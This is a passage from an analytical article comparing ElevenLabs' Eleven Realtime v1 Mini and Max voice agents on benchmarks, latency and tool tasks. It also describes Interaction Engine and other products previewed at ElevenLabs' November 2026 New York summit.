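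Max got 12 questions wrong and Mini got 241 wrong. Guessing would score about 37.5% overall because three of the four groups have only two possible answers, so Mini's 75.9% is less impressive than it looks. GPT-Realtime-2 got 34 wrong in May, according to an Artificial Analysis post listed by the aggregator backlist.

This test suits a cascade. The voices are synthetic and the answers depend only on the words, so an accurate transcript gives the language model all the information required to answer. Max's score is good evidence that it has a strong language model and an accurate recognizer. It reveals little about how Max would handle a distressed caller on a noisy line.

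Full-Duplex-Bench is more relevant to the old weaknesses of cascades because it tests whether an agent waits through pauses, takes its turn, handles interruptions and copes with brief acknowledgements such as "mm-hm". Artificial Analysis uses a subset of the original benchmark. Kim says both Realtime models score in the same range as fused models, which suggests that a well-tuned cascade can manage the timing of a conversation about as well as a fused model.

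The preference scores come from the Speech Agent Arena, the blind live-conversation test in which ElevenLabs' default agent scored 937 in August. Max's ten-point lead over Mini would give it 51% of the votes, nearly a tie. Based on the August ratings, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Preview would beat Max in 57% of comparisons, and Max would beat the default agent in 59%. These predictions are rough because the ratings come from different months and can shift as new agents join. One entry in Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* has a margin of 40 points either way.

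The cause of the improvement over the default agent is also unclear. The leaderboard lists that agent's components in July as Scribe v2 Realtime, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Eleven Flash v2, which conflicts with the account of the August test that names GPT-4o mini and Eleven v3. Either way, ElevenLabs has probably changed the language model, the voice and the tuning since then.

Mini and Max differ most on tool tasks, such as looking something up or making a booking. Mini failed about 40% of them and Max failed 13%. In August, Artificial Analysis reported scores of 94.7% for the leading system, which cost $4.80 an hour, and 91.5% for GPT-Realtime-2.1 High, which cost $10.75 an hour.

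These percentages seem to come from a small number of tasks. One leaderboard entry has a success rate of 77.8% with an interval from 66.9% to 85.8%, which implies about 70 tasks. If ElevenLabs' models attempted a similar number, Max is clearly better than Mini, but it trails GPT-Realtime-2.1 by only about four points, which could be due to chance.

Developers should therefore check which version they are using. The Realtime API defaults to Mini, while the ElevenAgents dashboard defaults to Max. An appointment line that accidentally runs on Mini could fail on many of its bookings.

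ElevenLabs published no result for 𝜏-Voice, which simulates customer-service cases and counts how many the agent resolves. The Chinese version of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, limits the current version of this test to full-duplex models, which can listen and speak at once. That may explain the omission.

This omission matters because these cases are probably much harder than the other tests. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) averaged scores from Big Bench Audio, Full-Duplex-Bench and an earlier version of 𝜏-Voice. GPT-Realtime-2 led with 77.2%, followed by xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 with 75.7%. If GPT-Realtime-2 scored 96.6% on reasoning and about 95% on conversation, its average means it resolved only about 40% of the service cases.

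### Why does the slower thinker start sooner?

In its release notes, ElevenLabs describes Mini as the fastest Realtime model and says that Max reasons before it answers. Yet Max started speaking 50 ms sooner than Mini in the test. ElevenLabs later fixed a bug in which a "Realtime Max opener" sometimes read a tool call aloud as if it were part of the reply. This suggests that Max may begin with a short phrase while the language model is still working on the answer, which could explain the earlier start.

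For example, "Let me work that out" takes about two seconds to say at 150 words per minute. If Max starts with a phrase like that after 0.57 seconds, the language model has until about 2.6 seconds to prepare the answer without a gap. The caller hears a response quickly but waits longer for the answer.

Kim writes that no model on the leaderboard is both faster and more accurate than Max. If Max uses openers in the test, this is true for the time to the first sound but may not be for the time to the answer. A builder can check by timing the first word that answers the question.

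### The speech model's share of 0.57 seconds

If Eleven v4 Turbo supplies the voice, its published latencies of 100 to 150 ms would make up 18% to 26% of Max's 570 ms. Speech accounts for only 9% of Twilio's 1,115 ms budget. Replacing a 100 ms speech model with v3 Conversational, which has a published latency of 165 ms, would make Max take about 11% longer to start speaking. A fast speech model matters more in Max than in Twilio's budget because Max's other stages add less delay.

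The steps before speech generation have only 420 to 470 ms in total. If Turbo waits for its usual eight words and the language model writes 80 tokens per second, collecting that text takes about 130 ms. The remaining 290 to 340 ms has to cover the language model's first token and whatever recognition and turn detection the test includes. That is possible if the language model starts before the turn detector is certain the user has finished, or if a short opening phrase goes straight to the speech model.

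Kim does not say when the measurement starts, so the 570 ms may leave out some or all of turn detection. It probably leaves out the phone network too. Adding Minessale's estimate of 120–200 ms for a phone call would raise the delay to 690–770 ms and reduce the speech model's share to between 13% and 22%.

### The New York Summit: what ElevenLabs previewed

ElevenLabs previewed a system called Interaction Engine at a summit in New York on 11 November 2026. *Building the interaction layer for AI* (Murphy, 2026) explains that the system decides when an agent should speak or stop, and can choose a different language model for each part of a conversation. For example, a cheap model could find out why a patient is calling, and a more capable one could take over if she has a complicated insurance problem.

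Suppose the expensive model costs ten times as much per reply as the cheap one, and 15 of the 20 replies in a call are simple. Using the cheap model for those 15 would cut the language model bill by about two-thirds. But the second model has to process the conversation so far when it takes over, which adds cost and possibly delay. The system also has to recognize which requests are difficult, because Mini's low score on tool tasks suggests that a weaker agent may fail at them.

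Builders can already set up a simpler version by hand, using a step in an ElevenAgents workflow that switches the language model for the rest of the conversation. Interaction Engine would automate that choice.

ElevenLabs also promised to help businesses fine-tune its voice models and certain open-source language models "in the coming months". Its researchers would use data from a company's live conversations and a measure the company chooses, such as customer satisfaction. This goes further than training a voice clone, which makes the model sound like a particular speaker. The dental practice might tune the voice to speak in a way that nervous patients respond to well. Satisfaction would be a risky measure on its own, since patients might rate a warm voice highly before discovering that it booked the wrong day.

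ElevenLabs' release notes up to late November show which products customers could use.

| Product | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Eleven Realtime v1 Mini and Max | available to every workspace |
| Training professional voice clones for v4 and v4 Turbo | available to every workspace |
| Scribe v3 Live Medical, speech recognition for healthcare calls | available to every ElevenAgents workspace |
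| Interaction Engine | previewed, with no release in the notes |
| Fine-tuning voice models on a company's own conversations | promised, with no release in the notes |

At the summit, ElevenLabs announced Memory, which would let agents remember returning customers, and Routines, which would automate work before and after calls. The notes also list no release of either feature.
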